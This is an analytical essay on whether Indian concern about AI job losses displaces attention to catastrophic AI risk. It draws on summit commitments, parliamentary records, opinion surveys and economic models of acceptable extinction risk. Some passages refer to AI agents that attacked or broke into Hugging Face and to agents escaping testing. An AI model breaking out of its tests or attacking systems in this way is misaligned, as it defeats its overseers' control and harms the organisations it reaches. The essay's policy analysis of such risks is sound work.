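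The companies' promises at the Delhi summit dealt more with jobs than with catastrophic risk. Leading AI developers promised to share anonymised data on how people use their products, so that governments could study the effects on work and skills, and to improve the testing of AI in more languages and cultural settings. At the Seoul summit in 2024, many of the same companies had promised to define intolerable risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks within limits. The Delhi promises contain nothing comparable and, like the Delhi declaration, were voluntary.

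This is some of the clearest evidence that economic questions took over space once given to catastrophic risk. It is weaker evidence that Indian worry about jobs caused this shift, because it had begun a year earlier in Paris. There, US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. India co-chaired that meeting, but anxiety among Indian programmers does not explain why France and the United States lost interest in the subject.

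Critics thought the Delhi agenda was too broad to give safety proper attention. One possible reply is that job displacement is itself a safety issue, as Balaraman Ravindran argues, so the companies' data on work would count as progress on safety. Testing in more languages also helps with safety in the narrower sense, because a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may grant it in a language its developers tested less. Neither point makes up for the missing commitments on loss of control, and data on who uses chatbots at work would not have helped contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

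### What ministers tell Parliament

In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, told the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, that India does not permit unrestricted use of high-risk AI (Lokmat Times, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). The official summary from the Press Information Bureau (2025) gives bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of AI's risks, but does not mention unemployment or loss of control among them.

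The assurance went further than the guidelines, which rely mainly on voluntary measures and advise regulators against requiring approvals or licences unless they judge them necessary. Existing laws apply to AI, so a company that uses it to commit fraud or break data protection law can face penalties. But the guidelines provide no power to stop a developer from releasing a powerful new model if no law has yet been broken.

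Members of Parliament have shown more interest in binding rules against the misuse of AI. In September 2025, in a report on fake news, the parliamentary committee on communications and IT asked the government to consider licensing people who create content with AI and requiring labels on that content. The committee was concerned about deception of the public, though TCS had already announced its layoffs.

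Parliamentary questions would be a good place to look for crowding out because their number is limited. The Lok Sabha, the lower house, lists only 20 for oral answer on each sitting day. Both houses publish their questions online, so researchers could sort those on AI by subject and check whether questions about safety become rarer in the weeks after large layoffs, which a handful of replies and reports cannot show.

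### Binding rules on deepfakes and cyberattacks

The Indian government has acted against deepfakes, which suggests that worry about jobs has not made it neglect other AI dangers in general. In February 2026 it amended the Information Technology Rules to cover "synthetically generated information". Platforms must make sure that realistic AI-made images, audio and video are labelled, and large social media companies must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers. The amendment also cut the deadline for removing unlawful content after an official order from 36 hours to three.

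These duties have force because Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects a platform from liability for what its users post only as long as it meets certain conditions. A company that ignores the rules can lose that protection and face legal action over its users' content. The guidelines put no similar pressure on an employer that replaces staff with AI, or on a developer whose agents escape a test.

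The government introduced the deepfake rules after a year of bad news about IT jobs, which is strong evidence that worry about job losses does not displace all concern about AI safety. But the government might not act as readily on catastrophic risk. Deepfakes already had many victims, including politicians, and the platforms bear most of the cost of compliance. The three-hour deadline for removing content covers all unlawful material, so the government gained more control over online speech as well as protection against fabricated video. None of these incentives would apply to funding research on rogue AI.

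Cybersecurity also has binding rules. Since 2022 the national cyber agency, CERT-In, has required organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours, and its list of incidents includes attacks on AI systems. If an AI agent broke into an Indian company's servers, the company would have to report it. The rule is less useful when a system misbehaves inside its developer's laboratory without breaking into anything. The guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents for such cases, but organisations would report to it voluntarily and without fear of penalties.

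### One group for jobs and safety

Jobs and safety compete when they depend on the same budget, staff or meeting, but they need not compete when different ministries handle them. A retraining scheme at the labour ministry, for example, uses none of CERT-In's engineers. Until April 2026 the government's plans kept the two mostly separate. The guidelines had proposed an AI Governance Group without a seat for the labour ministry, and the Economic Survey called for an AI Economic Council separate from that group.

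The government combined the two ideas in a single body on April 13, 2026. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) created it through a memorandum, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*. The group's first term of reference, on coordinating policy across ministries, repeats the guidelines almost word for word. Its work on employment comes from the Survey. The group is to assess AI's effects on the labour market in advance, prepare a ten-year deployment plan, and sort AI uses into those to deploy, pilot or defer, according to Angel One's *Centre Sets Up AI Governance and Economic Group for National AI Strategy*.

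The Survey's labour proposals had thus become part of a government body's remit in under three months. This is the best evidence in the official record that jobs could crowd out safety, because officials who must plan for ten years of changes in employment will have less time for other work. The group's membership is mixed evidence for this. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* lists the chief economic adviser and the top official for economic affairs, but also the principal scientific adviser and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. MeitY has since set up an expert committee to advise the group. The guidelines had suggested that this committee include specialists in frontier technology, law, public administration and national security, but did not mention labour economists.

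Vaishnaw, who chairs the group, is also the minister for railways and for information and broadcasting. His time is probably the group's scarcest resource, and he may spend more of it on train accidents than on layoffs.

The group has considered regulation alongside its economic duties. Two weeks after it was created, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the group was likely to argue for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including developers of large language models. The government has not published minutes of the group's meetings, which would show how much time it gives to economic issues and to regulation.

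### The turn towards a law

By October 2026 the government had changed its mind about legislation. On October 8 Vaishnaw announced that a consultation paper on regulating AI would appear within a month, and called safety "the most important point", according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The paper would also cover skills and ways to ensure that nobody is left behind. On October 23 he said that AI's risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

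Worry about jobs had not gone away in the meantime. Entry-level IT hiring had fallen sharply over the previous year, and Vaishnaw's announcement dealt with both jobs and safety. Official interest in safety therefore rose while the job market for graduates was getting worse, the opposite of what would happen if worry about jobs simply crowded out concern about safety. This does not show that the two concerns reinforce each other, either. More capable AI could have increased both, and the Hugging Face break-in had given ministers a separate reason to act.

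The minister also had a narrow idea of safety. His examples were deepfakes and cyberattacks, which are forms of misuse, and he expected industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with them. A law that covered only such misuse would strengthen India's existing protections but would not change how the guidelines treat loss of control.

On December 6 the ministry attributed the consultation paper's delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which linked the delay to global concern about AI and encryption. Officials may have found that their draft was out of date because of newer models, or may have needed an excuse for missing a deadline, but the reason they gave was the growing power of AI, not the job market.

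## Other explanations for low concern about catastrophic risk

Worry about jobs is unlikely to be the main reason why few Indians raise the danger of an AI catastrophe, because Indians worry about jobs less than people in most rich countries. Business Standard reports that in the 37-country survey Lippert describes, people in countries with higher income per person were generally more likely to expect job losses. If fear of layoffs displaced fear of catastrophe, the effect should be stronger among Americans than among Indians. Low awareness of AI is a better explanation for most of the Indian public, but it does not explain the views of senior officials, who know the arguments about catastrophe and have put growth first.

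### Low awareness

In its 2025 survey, Pew Research Center interviewed a national sample of Indians face to face. Many had heard nothing about AI or gave no answer.

| Spring 2025 | India | Median of 25 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard or read a lot about AI | 14% | 34% |
| Had heard or read a little | 32% | 47% |
| Had heard or read nothing | 35% | 14% |
| Gave no answer about awareness | 19% | 0% |
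| More concerned than excited | 19% | 34% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 39% | 42% |
| More excited than concerned | 16% | 16% |
| Gave no answer about feelings | 26% | 3% |
| Trusted their own country to regulate AI | 89% | 55% |

India had more people who gave no answer about their feelings than any other country. Leaving them out raises the share of Indians who were mainly concerned from 19% to 26%, which closes nearly half the gap with the median.

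If low awareness is the cause, Indians who know little about AI should worry little about layoffs or catastrophe, and both worries should grow as they learn more. If job worries are crowding out concern about catastrophe, then among equally informed Indians, those most afraid for their jobs should fear catastrophe least. The age pattern fits the awareness explanation. Indians under 35 were about twice as likely as those aged 50 and over to have heard a lot about AI (19% against 9%), and a year later young Indians were also more likely to expect job losses.

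But people who know more about AI are not always more concerned. Pew found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per person and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the same survey's figures, the correlation between the share who had heard a lot and the share who were mainly concerned is only about 0.36. In Japan, 53% had heard a lot and 28% were mainly concerned, while in Brazil the shares were 22% and 48%. Within many countries, people who had heard a lot were more likely to be mainly excited. In South Korea, 39% of them were, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

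These answers are about AI in daily life, so they are weak evidence of people's views on catastrophic risk. A student in Pune can hear about AI every day from teachers, advertisements and friends without ever hearing the argument that people could lose control of it. The number of Indians who know that argument matters more here, but none of the surveys described so far measured it.

### Trust in the government and in present safeguards

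People can also know about a danger but assume that someone is dealing with it. In the Pew survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the largest share of any country surveyed, and 71% had "a lot" of trust. In the online study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 73% of Indian respondents believed current safeguards were sufficient. Apeejay News reported that a majority of Indians in Ipsos's 2025 survey trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly.

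Much of this trust cannot be a judgement about AI policy. Only 46% of Indians told Pew that they had heard anything about AI, so at least 43% trusted India to regulate a technology they did not say they had heard of. Only 41% of the Melbourne and KPMG respondents were aware of any AI regulations or policies in India. The answers probably reflect general goodwill towards each government. Among Indians, 64% trusted the United States to regulate AI, but only 27% trusted China. In most countries, supporters of the governing party had the most trust in their own country to regulate it.

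If trust keeps concern low, a visible failure of regulation should raise concern about catastrophe even if the job market does not change. Comparisons between countries give this explanation some support. In Pew's data, countries where more people trust their own country to regulate AI tend to have fewer people who are mainly concerned about it (a correlation of about −0.5). India had the most trust and the second-lowest concern. Stanford HAI reports a similar pattern in Southeast Asia, where people are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

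The evidence from within India is weaker. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country's regulation significantly more than people who were mainly concerned, but India was not one of them. This may be because nearly everyone in India expressed trust, which left little room for a difference. Most of the Melbourne and KPMG respondents also wanted laws against AI-generated misinformation despite their trust. Trust could help explain why Indians don't demand protection from catastrophe, but it doesn't explain well why so few mention the danger at all.

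### Distance from the developers

Transformer points out that only the United States and China can build frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Indians who have thought about catastrophe may conclude that Americans and Chinese will decide whether it happens. Balaraman Ravindran told Carnegie India's Nidhi Singh that India has to rely on other countries' frontier models even to find weaknesses in its own software. He wants India to try to join the two leading countries, and admitted he had no good answer to unequal access.

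If distance from frontier AI explains low concern about catastrophe, concern should also be low in rich countries without a frontier developer. It should rise in India when Indian companies build more powerful systems or when a rogue agent damages an Indian bank or hospital. Neither pattern would be expected if worry about job losses were crowding out concern about catastrophe. The available figures cover only general concern about AI, and they do not support the distance explanation. About half of Italians, Australians and Greeks were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, a similar share to that in the United States.

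Distance from AI development may influence governments more. *Existential Risks* (2026), by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, lists extreme risks from AI among the group's three main concerns, along with global war and the nuclear arms race. In a later report, quoted in Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the group argues that some countries avoid discussing extreme risks because their perception of these risks depends on how developed their own AI industries are.

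### The argument that catastrophe is a rich-country priority

Some people have considered the danger of an AI catastrophe and decided that it should not come first for poorer countries. Singh and Vale make this argument most fully in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*. They argue that a threat's severity depends partly on how exposed and vulnerable people are. Poorer countries have weaker safety nets, so a shock that a rich country could absorb might destroy lives there. According to Singh and Vale, AI developed in rich countries is already causing such shocks through autonomous weapons, electronic waste and the loss of outsourced work. They conclude that these harms deserve more concern than a future superintelligence, which they say attracts attention partly because it is easy to picture.

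Several prominent Indians hold related views:

- S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said in July 2024 that people in the West exaggerate AI's risks much more, according to Rediff's *AI Fears vs. Opportunities*.
- Abhishek Singh, head of the IndiaAI Mission, told Transformer before the Delhi summit that the conversation had "moved on from Bletchley Park" and that the worst had not come true, though he accepted that risks remained.
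- Ravindran said that in countries where AI could improve basic health care and education, it was wrong to open the discussion with a "0.0001 percent existential risk". He gave no basis for that number.
- The economist Shruti Rajagopalan contrasts rich countries' focus on the dangers of machine learning with India's more pressing question of human learning (Rajagopalan).

The digital anthropologist Payal Arora calls pessimism a privilege, but accepts in *The privilege of pessimism* (2025) that fears about new technology are legitimate. In an essay for Imminent, Arora describes two decades of fieldwork, from Brazilian favelas to Indian classrooms, in which people were excited about technology rather than afraid of it. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a Gallup survey of 37 countries, with high worry in the West. But attitudes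 do not consistently differ between rich and poor countries. In Pew's survey, Brazilians were almost as likely as Americans to be mainly concerned about AI, and Indians were no more likely than the median to be mainly excited.

These views differ on job loss. Singh and Vale count it among the harms that matter more than superintelligence, which is close to the claim that worry about jobs takes priority over worry about catastrophe. Abdelsattar (2025), in *'Fear is a privilege'*, an interview with Arora, instead lists job displacement among what people in Silicon Valley and Brussels dread. On that view, fear for jobs is as much a rich-country worry as fear of extinction.

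If Indians hold such views after considering the arguments, better news about employment would not make them more worried about catastrophe, whereas crowding out predicts that it would. They would become more worried only if they changed their minds about how likely catastrophe is or whom it would hurt. Singh and Vale's own starting point gives Indians with these views a reason to reconsider, because people who are more vulnerable to lost work and pollution are probably also more vulnerable to an engineered disease.

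Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) make a related argument in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. They argue that what people regard as AI's worst case depends partly on their culture, and that without broad agreement, rich countries and companies will shape the rules to suit their own interests. This is a good reason to include Indians in discussions of catastrophic risk, but it does not reduce the risk.

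### Replies from Indian organisations

A January 2026 paper by Strategic Foresight Group warned that terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen and that India's dense population and porous borders could make such an attack worse, according to StratNews Global's *Paper Flags AI's Emerging National Security Risks*. The group also worries that AI could start a nuclear war by malfunctioning inside systems that advise military commanders. India's distance from California would not protect it from such a war, because India and its neighbours China and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons.

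The paper recommends that India's National Security Council rehearse such scenarios with engineers who specialise in advanced models. It also gives nationalists a reason to care about extreme risks, because India could come to depend on a few foreign companies or governments for defence and health security if they control the most powerful AI.

The group says Indians can also do something about systems built elsewhere. Founding Fuel explains its proposal for "demand-side governance", in which a country with a large market sets safety conditions for the AI that its banks, hospitals and ministries buy. This would give India influence over the systems used there, but it would help less with an agent that escapes during testing in an American laboratory, before anyone tries to sell it to India. For the most dangerous scientific models, the group wants both the developer and independent overseers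 to approve a release.

India could also use diplomacy. *India's AI Gambit*, a report by Strategic Foresight Group, argues that the country can "legitimately demand responsible behaviour" from AI leaders. In the foreword, Pankaj Saran, who heads NatStrat, writes that India's diplomatic and national security structures have a role in steering its AI ambitions responsibly, at home and abroad. These ideas have reached Indian security officials. Alok Joshi, chairman of the government's National Security Advisory Board, launched the report at an event Saran opened.

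Another reply is that safety is part of development. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, gives the example of a system that advises small farmers on crops. If the system is accurate on average but confidently wrong in an unusual season, it could ruin the farmers it was meant to help. This argument should appeal to officials who care mainly about growth, though it supports testing for everyday failures more directly than it supports preparing for mass death.

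Indian specialists disagree about catastrophic risk, so it would be wrong to treat concern about it as foreign to India. But the views of a few think tanks and researchers are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

### Growth framing as a shared rival

Officials who put growth first have played down both job losses and catastrophic risk. In a December 2024 speech, Krishnan said that generative AI probably threatened jobs less in India than in the West, and that there was no need to regulate AI for an "existential crisis", according to Deccan Herald's *Work on to assess safety of AI*. He later told the IT industry, the sector most exposed to AI, that it had no reason to be afraid, Outlook Business reported.

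In *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), an interview with the American think tank CSIS, Krishnan gave two main reasons for this optimism. White-collar jobs, which AI threatens most, make up a smaller share of employment in India than in rich countries. Indians also see AI as probably their one chance to "leapfrog", or skip stages of development that other countries went through. He said the prime minister had repeatedly urged people not to fear AI, and that this was why the organisers had named the Delhi meeting the AI Impact Summit and tried to shift its emphasis away from safety.

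His account is the best direct evidence that framing AI in terms of growth lowered the priority of safety in Indian policy. He does not mention fear of layoffs as a reason for the change. In MeitY's *India Must Harness AI as a Force for Social Good* (2025), Krishnan similarly called AI perhaps the most crucial technology for making India a developed nation.

If presenting AI as a source of economic growth pushes both worries aside, people should worry little about either jobs or catastrophe while they are enthusiastic about AI, and more about both when the enthusiasm fades. If worry about jobs displaces concern about catastrophe, that concern should fall as worry about jobs rises. Official policy in 2026 fits the first explanation better, since ministers moved towards an AI law as graduates found it harder to get IT jobs.

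Growth framing is not unique to India, however. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley summit declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in Delhi's. More than half of the decline came before India hosted the summit.

Growth framing has also coexisted with concern about some dangers. In the July 2024 speech that Rediff reported, Krishnan called misinformation and impersonation real fears, especially in democracies. This may be because growth framing mainly reduces concern about dangers whose remedies might slow the spread of AI. Labelling deepfakes does little to slow it, but delaying the release of a powerful model might.

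It is harder to tell whether growth framing shapes public opinion. Krishnan described his ministry as primarily a promoter of the technology, so optimism is part of his job. Ordinary Indians may be optimistic because they have heard politicians praise AI, or because nobody has told them about the dangers. Sundeep Waslekar, president of Strategic Foresight Group, writes that existential risk "seemed distant, even abstract" to governments compared with economic growth and social inclusion, according to Founding Fuel. This one observation is consistent with both the distance and growth-framing explanations.

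### Which explanations fit best

| Explanation | Where it fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Low awareness | The general public | Officials know the arguments, and in many countries better-informed people are more excited |
| Trust in government | Low demand for protection from catastrophe | Most online respondents still want action on misinformation |
| Distance from developers | Governments without frontier companies | General concern is high in Italy, Australia and Greece |
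| A rich-country priority | Scholars and officials who have considered the danger | Indian security specialists reject it |
| Growth framing | National policy up to early 2026 | The government still made rules on deepfakes |
| Crowding out by job worries | Possibly some IT workers | Fear for jobs is lower in India than in most rich countries |

Several of these causes probably operate at once. For the public, low awareness has the strongest support because it explains both the missing answers and the low levels of worry about jobs and catastrophe. But someone who never mentions catastrophe might instead have heard of the risk and assumed that the government had it under control. Interviewers could separate these groups by asking whether people had heard of the risk before, explaining it, and then asking whether they trusted the government to prevent such a disaster.

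The causes of officials' attitudes are also hard to separate. Officials may have been less concerned because loss of control seemed remote, or because they saw AI mainly as a source of economic growth. Both explanations would predict the government's move towards a law, because the Hugging Face break-in had made loss of control seem less remote and weak graduate hiring had made AI's economic promise less convincing.

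The layoffs experiment proposed earlier could help separate growth framing from crowding out if some participants read an article about AI raising Indian incomes. If the article lowered worry about both jobs and catastrophe, that would support growth framing as an explanation for low concern. If it lowered worry about jobs but raised worry about catastrophe, that would support crowding out.

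## Whether a developing economy is right to put jobs first

A developing economy can reasonably spend more on jobs than on preventing an AI catastrophe, but that does not justify ignoring catastrophe. Standard economic models suggest that poorer people might accept more danger in return for much higher incomes. That argument fails if AI makes people poorer, as those who fear mass job losses expect. India's limited influence over frontier AI is a better reason for doing less to prevent a catastrophe, but it applies mainly to expensive research on systems built elsewhere.

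### The case for jobs first

People who defend putting jobs first give four main reasons. They argue that extra income matters more to poorer people, that job losses are nearer and more likely than catastrophe, that India has weak safety nets, and that India has little influence over the companies that build the most powerful AI.

Economists express the point about income with a utility function, which converts a person's consumption into a measure of wellbeing. In the most common version, logarithmic utility, an extra 1,000 rupees does eight times as much good for someone who consumes one-eighth as much. This is a strong argument for growth in a poor country, but a weaker one for protecting IT jobs, because salaried engineers are among the better-off Indians and gain less from an extra rupee than farm labourers do. Layoffs also hurt the drivers, cooks and shopkeepers who depend on engineers'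 spending. But if that is the concern, the government should aim to protect the incomes of poorer Indians generally, and protecting IT jobs is only one way to do that.

Layoffs have already begun, so it makes sense to prepare for them now. But a danger's importance depends on its size as well as its likelihood. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker has 40 years left to live and values each of them at four years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, a 20% chance of losing half of all consumption for three years is as bad for this worker as losing about 0.4 years' consumption. A 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is as bad as losing about 1.6 years' consumption, four times as much.

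The two dangers would be equally serious if the chance of death were about 0.3%. At the 0.0001% that Balaraman Ravindran mentioned, the layoff would matter over 2,000 times more than the risk of death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These estimates are only opinions, but the gap between them and Ravindran's number is so large that it matters far more to the argument than India's income level.

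Weak safety nets make unemployment more harmful. A family without savings or severance pay may have to take a child out of school when a salary stops. The same family would also be very vulnerable to an engineered disease. In the 2020 national lockdown, India's government accepted a large economic loss to reduce a risk of death, even though the country was fairly poor, and many workers suffered badly because they had nothing to fall back on. It would be sensible to build better income support, which would help in both a wave of layoffs and a pandemic.

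### How Jones weighs growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on how much they value staying alive compared with consuming more. American policymakers typically value a life at around $10 million, which means people would give up about $1,000 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption, a ratio Jones calls *v*.

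In the simplest version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. As people get richer, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, *v*, rises because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. They should stop using the AI when *v* equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With a 1% risk, that happens when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

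How soon people reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is called the curvature of the utility function. Logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1. The table gives Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1%.

| Curvature | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with the start | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
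| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Jones made up the 1% risk to illustrate the argument, and the results are very sensitive to it. If the risk is 2% a year, Americans should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility, because the value of the lives at risk exceeds the gain.

Jones points out that people with low consumption would be more willing to gamble with their lives to reach a much higher standard of living. In the model, if a country has one-eighth of American consumption and logarithmic utility, its people would want to use the AI for about 11 years at a 2% yearly risk of extinction. Their consumption would roughly triple, and they would accept a 19% chance of extinction. Americans would refuse to use it at all. Since extinction would kill both populations, the two countries could not each follow their own preference.

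In a second version of the model, people face a single risk when they adopt the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. Faster growth without AI lowers this limit, because people have more to lose. With a curvature of 2 and an AI that makes consumption infinite, the limit is 7% for an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year, and under 4% for one that would grow by 6%. India's economy already grows quickly, which weakens the argument that it has to take the risk.

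Better health has the opposite effect, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If an AI that raises growth to 10% also halved the death rate, the limit on acceptable risk would rise from about 5% to 29%, again with a curvature of 2. An Indian who hopes that AI will cure tuberculosis therefore has a better argument for accepting risk than one who hopes for a larger salary, though neither argument depends on protecting jobs.

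### A worked example

A simpler calculation, with illustrative inputs throughout, compares a rich country with a poorer one. In each country, AI doubles consumption once and carries a one-off chance of extinction. The richer country has American consumption and a *v* of 6, and the poorer country has one-eighth as much consumption.

Let *v* be the wellbeing from a year of life at current income, with death counted as zero. If utility is logarithmic, a rise in income adds *g*, the increase in the logarithm of income, which is 0.69 for a doubling. If the chance of extinction is *d*, people who accept the gamble have an expected wellbeing of (1 − *d*) × (*v* + *g*). They should accept only if this exceeds *v*, so the highest acceptable risk is *g*/(*v* + *g*).

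For the richer country, that is 0.69 divided by 6.69, or about 10%. In the poorer country, *v* is lower by the logarithm of 8, at about 3.9, so the highest acceptable risk is about 15%. The doubling adds the same wellbeing in both countries, so the poorer country accepts more risk only because the model assumes that its people value a year of life at fewer years' consumption.

| Curvature | Richer country: *v* | Richer country: highest acceptable risk | Poorer country: *v* | Poorer country: highest acceptable risk |
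|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 | 10% | 3.9 | 15% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 9% | 0.8 | 41% |
| 2 | 6 | 8% | Below zero | No sensible answer |

The difference between the countries grows quickly with the curvature, but at a curvature of 2 the model implies that people in the poorer country would be better off dead, which is absurd. The 41% is also suspect, because it depends on people valuing a year of life at less than a year's consumption. Jones, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, notes that this ratio, *v*, should probably not be below 1, since people would give up their consumption to be alive to consume.

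*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, identifies a deeper problem with this kind of model. Such models use one number for both how people trade consumption now against consumption later and how much existential risk humanity should accept. How people save may be poor evidence for the second.

The 15% is more plausible than the 41%, but it depends on the starting value of *v*. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) uses logarithmic utility to estimate *v* in 101 countries in 2019. The estimates average 2.7, with 5 for the United States and just under 2 for Ethiopia. If the richer country in the example had a *v* of 5, the two limits would be 12% and 19%.

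### Whether poorer people put less value on survival

Adhami and colleagues calculated *v* for other countries from American data because good local evidence is scarce, so their figures cannot be used to confirm that people in poorer countries value life less relative to consumption. Direct studies give some reason to doubt that they do.

Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, calculate that the average value of a life is about $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries, which include India, and $6.4 million in high-income ones. These figures measure what people can afford to pay for a lower risk of death, not how much their lives matter. The model's result depends on whether the value of life falls faster than income does.

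People in a poorer country may not accept more risk than people in a richer one. In *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi (2018) found that in poorer countries the value people place on life is roughly proportional to income, so a person with half the income would pay about half as much for the same reduction in risk. If that proportion held all the way up to American incomes, *v* would be 6 in the poorer country too, and its people would accept the same 10% risk as people in the richer country. Some other estimates show the value of life falling faster than income, which would support Jones's expectation.

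Indian evidence is limited. *Value of Statistical Life in India* compares wages in more and less dangerous jobs and puts the value of a statistical life at 44.69 million rupees ($640,000), about 50% higher than the average for lower-middle-income countries. It also finds that the usual method of adapting foreign estimates underestimates the Indian value. Studies using other methods have produced much lower values for India, so this estimate should not be given too much weight.

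Surveys of very poor people point in the same direction as the Indian wage study. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya whose average consumption was $329 a year. The researchers used pictures to explain small probabilities, then asked people what they would pay, in instalments over ten years, for a lower risk of death. The answers implied a value of about $67,000 to $90,000 per life after adjusting for local prices. Redfern and colleagues concluded that the value of life in poor countries may be higher than estimates based on rich countries suggest.

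The researchers also asked participants to choose, for their community, between programmes that save lives and programmes that give cash. About 38% chose to prevent child deaths however much cash was on offer, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025). Some may have answered this way because refusing to save a child felt wrong, and they might choose differently with a real budget. But the answers do not support the idea that poor people readily trade lives for income.

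### Fear of job loss is a reason to accept less risk

Even if poorer people accept more risk, in the model that risk is acceptable only in return for gains. If AI lowers incomes, *g* is negative and so is the highest acceptable risk, which means that no added danger is acceptable. If AI reduced everyone's income in the poorer country by 10%, it would have to improve the country's chance of survival by about 3% to make up for the loss.

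Someone who expects AI to make India poorer therefore cannot use the country's poverty as a reason to tolerate the risk of a catastrophe. Only people who see AI as a source of growth can make that economic argument, and it weakens if they are wrong about who will gain.

AI could raise average income and still put many people out of work. If everyone in the poorer country gains 20% in income, the highest acceptable extinction risk is about 4.4%, assuming logarithmic utility. If 90% of people gain 20% but the rest lose half their income, the acceptable risk falls to about 2.4%, even though average income still rises by 13%. The losses of that 10% offset much of the benefit to everyone else, so compensating them would restore some of the case for taking the risk.

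A government could reply that American companies will build the technology whatever Indians think, so it should spend its money on retraining. This position is more reasonable because it concerns what India can change rather than how much danger Indians should accept. It also means that whether jobs should come first depends on what each rupee would achieve.

### Safety as a luxury

Economic growth could eventually reduce existential risk by making societies willing to pay more for safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies this with a model in which better technology raises both consumption and the yearly chance of catastrophe. In the model, a government acting for everyone decides how much consumption to give up for safety.

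While people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety, because they need the consumption and the future is not yet valuable enough to justify giving any up. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner devotes a growing share of income to safety. The yearly risk first rises, then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve" and describe safety as a luxury. In the model, people have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the curvature is above 1, because otherwise spending on safety never grows quickly enough.

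In their illustrative simulation, the risk today is about 0.1% a year and begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is roughly 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would spend less time in the dangerous period.

The planner in the model governs the whole world, and a poor society in the model faces less danger because its technology is less advanced. India has fairly low incomes but is exposed to the same frontier AI as California, a combination the model does not include. The model therefore does not show that India would be right to leave safety until later. If India waited until it was as rich as the United States, it could go through the most dangerous years without protection.

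The model also gives little support for protecting particular jobs. It implies that technological progress should be faster across the board, whereas a government that puts jobs first may want to slow automation, for example by delaying AI to keep call centres open.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are not an argument against regulating dangerous technology. Growth lowers risk in their model partly because it brings strict regulation sooner. They also assume that governments make good decisions. When the danger comes from developing a technology rather than living with it, they find that faster progress may raise or lower the total risk. The fear that an AI system will escape during testing seems closer to this case.

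In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, because some dangerous technology already exists and progress can help people deal with it. This counts against halting development, but it does not show that the present pace is safe. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* suggests that countries may take large risks, however rich they are, because they fear falling behind or being conquered. If so, higher incomes alone won't make the United States or China more careful, and India can't count on them to solve the problem as they grow.

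### Who should pay for safety

India's limited influence over frontier AI is the strongest reason for it to concentrate on jobs. Preventing human extinction is a global public good, so everyone benefits whether or not they helped to pay for it. If engineers in San Francisco find a way to stop rogue AI agents, people in Chennai will be safer even if India contributed nothing. Each country therefore has an incentive to let others pay, and the world spends too little on prevention.

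Large countries have less reason to free-ride than small ones. Suppose a project would save lives evenly across the world, and its total benefit, counting every life equally, is ten times its cost. India has more than a sixth of the world's people and would receive that share of the benefit, so it could pay for the whole project and still gain more than it spent. A country of 8 million people that paid for the project would get back only about 1% of the cost.

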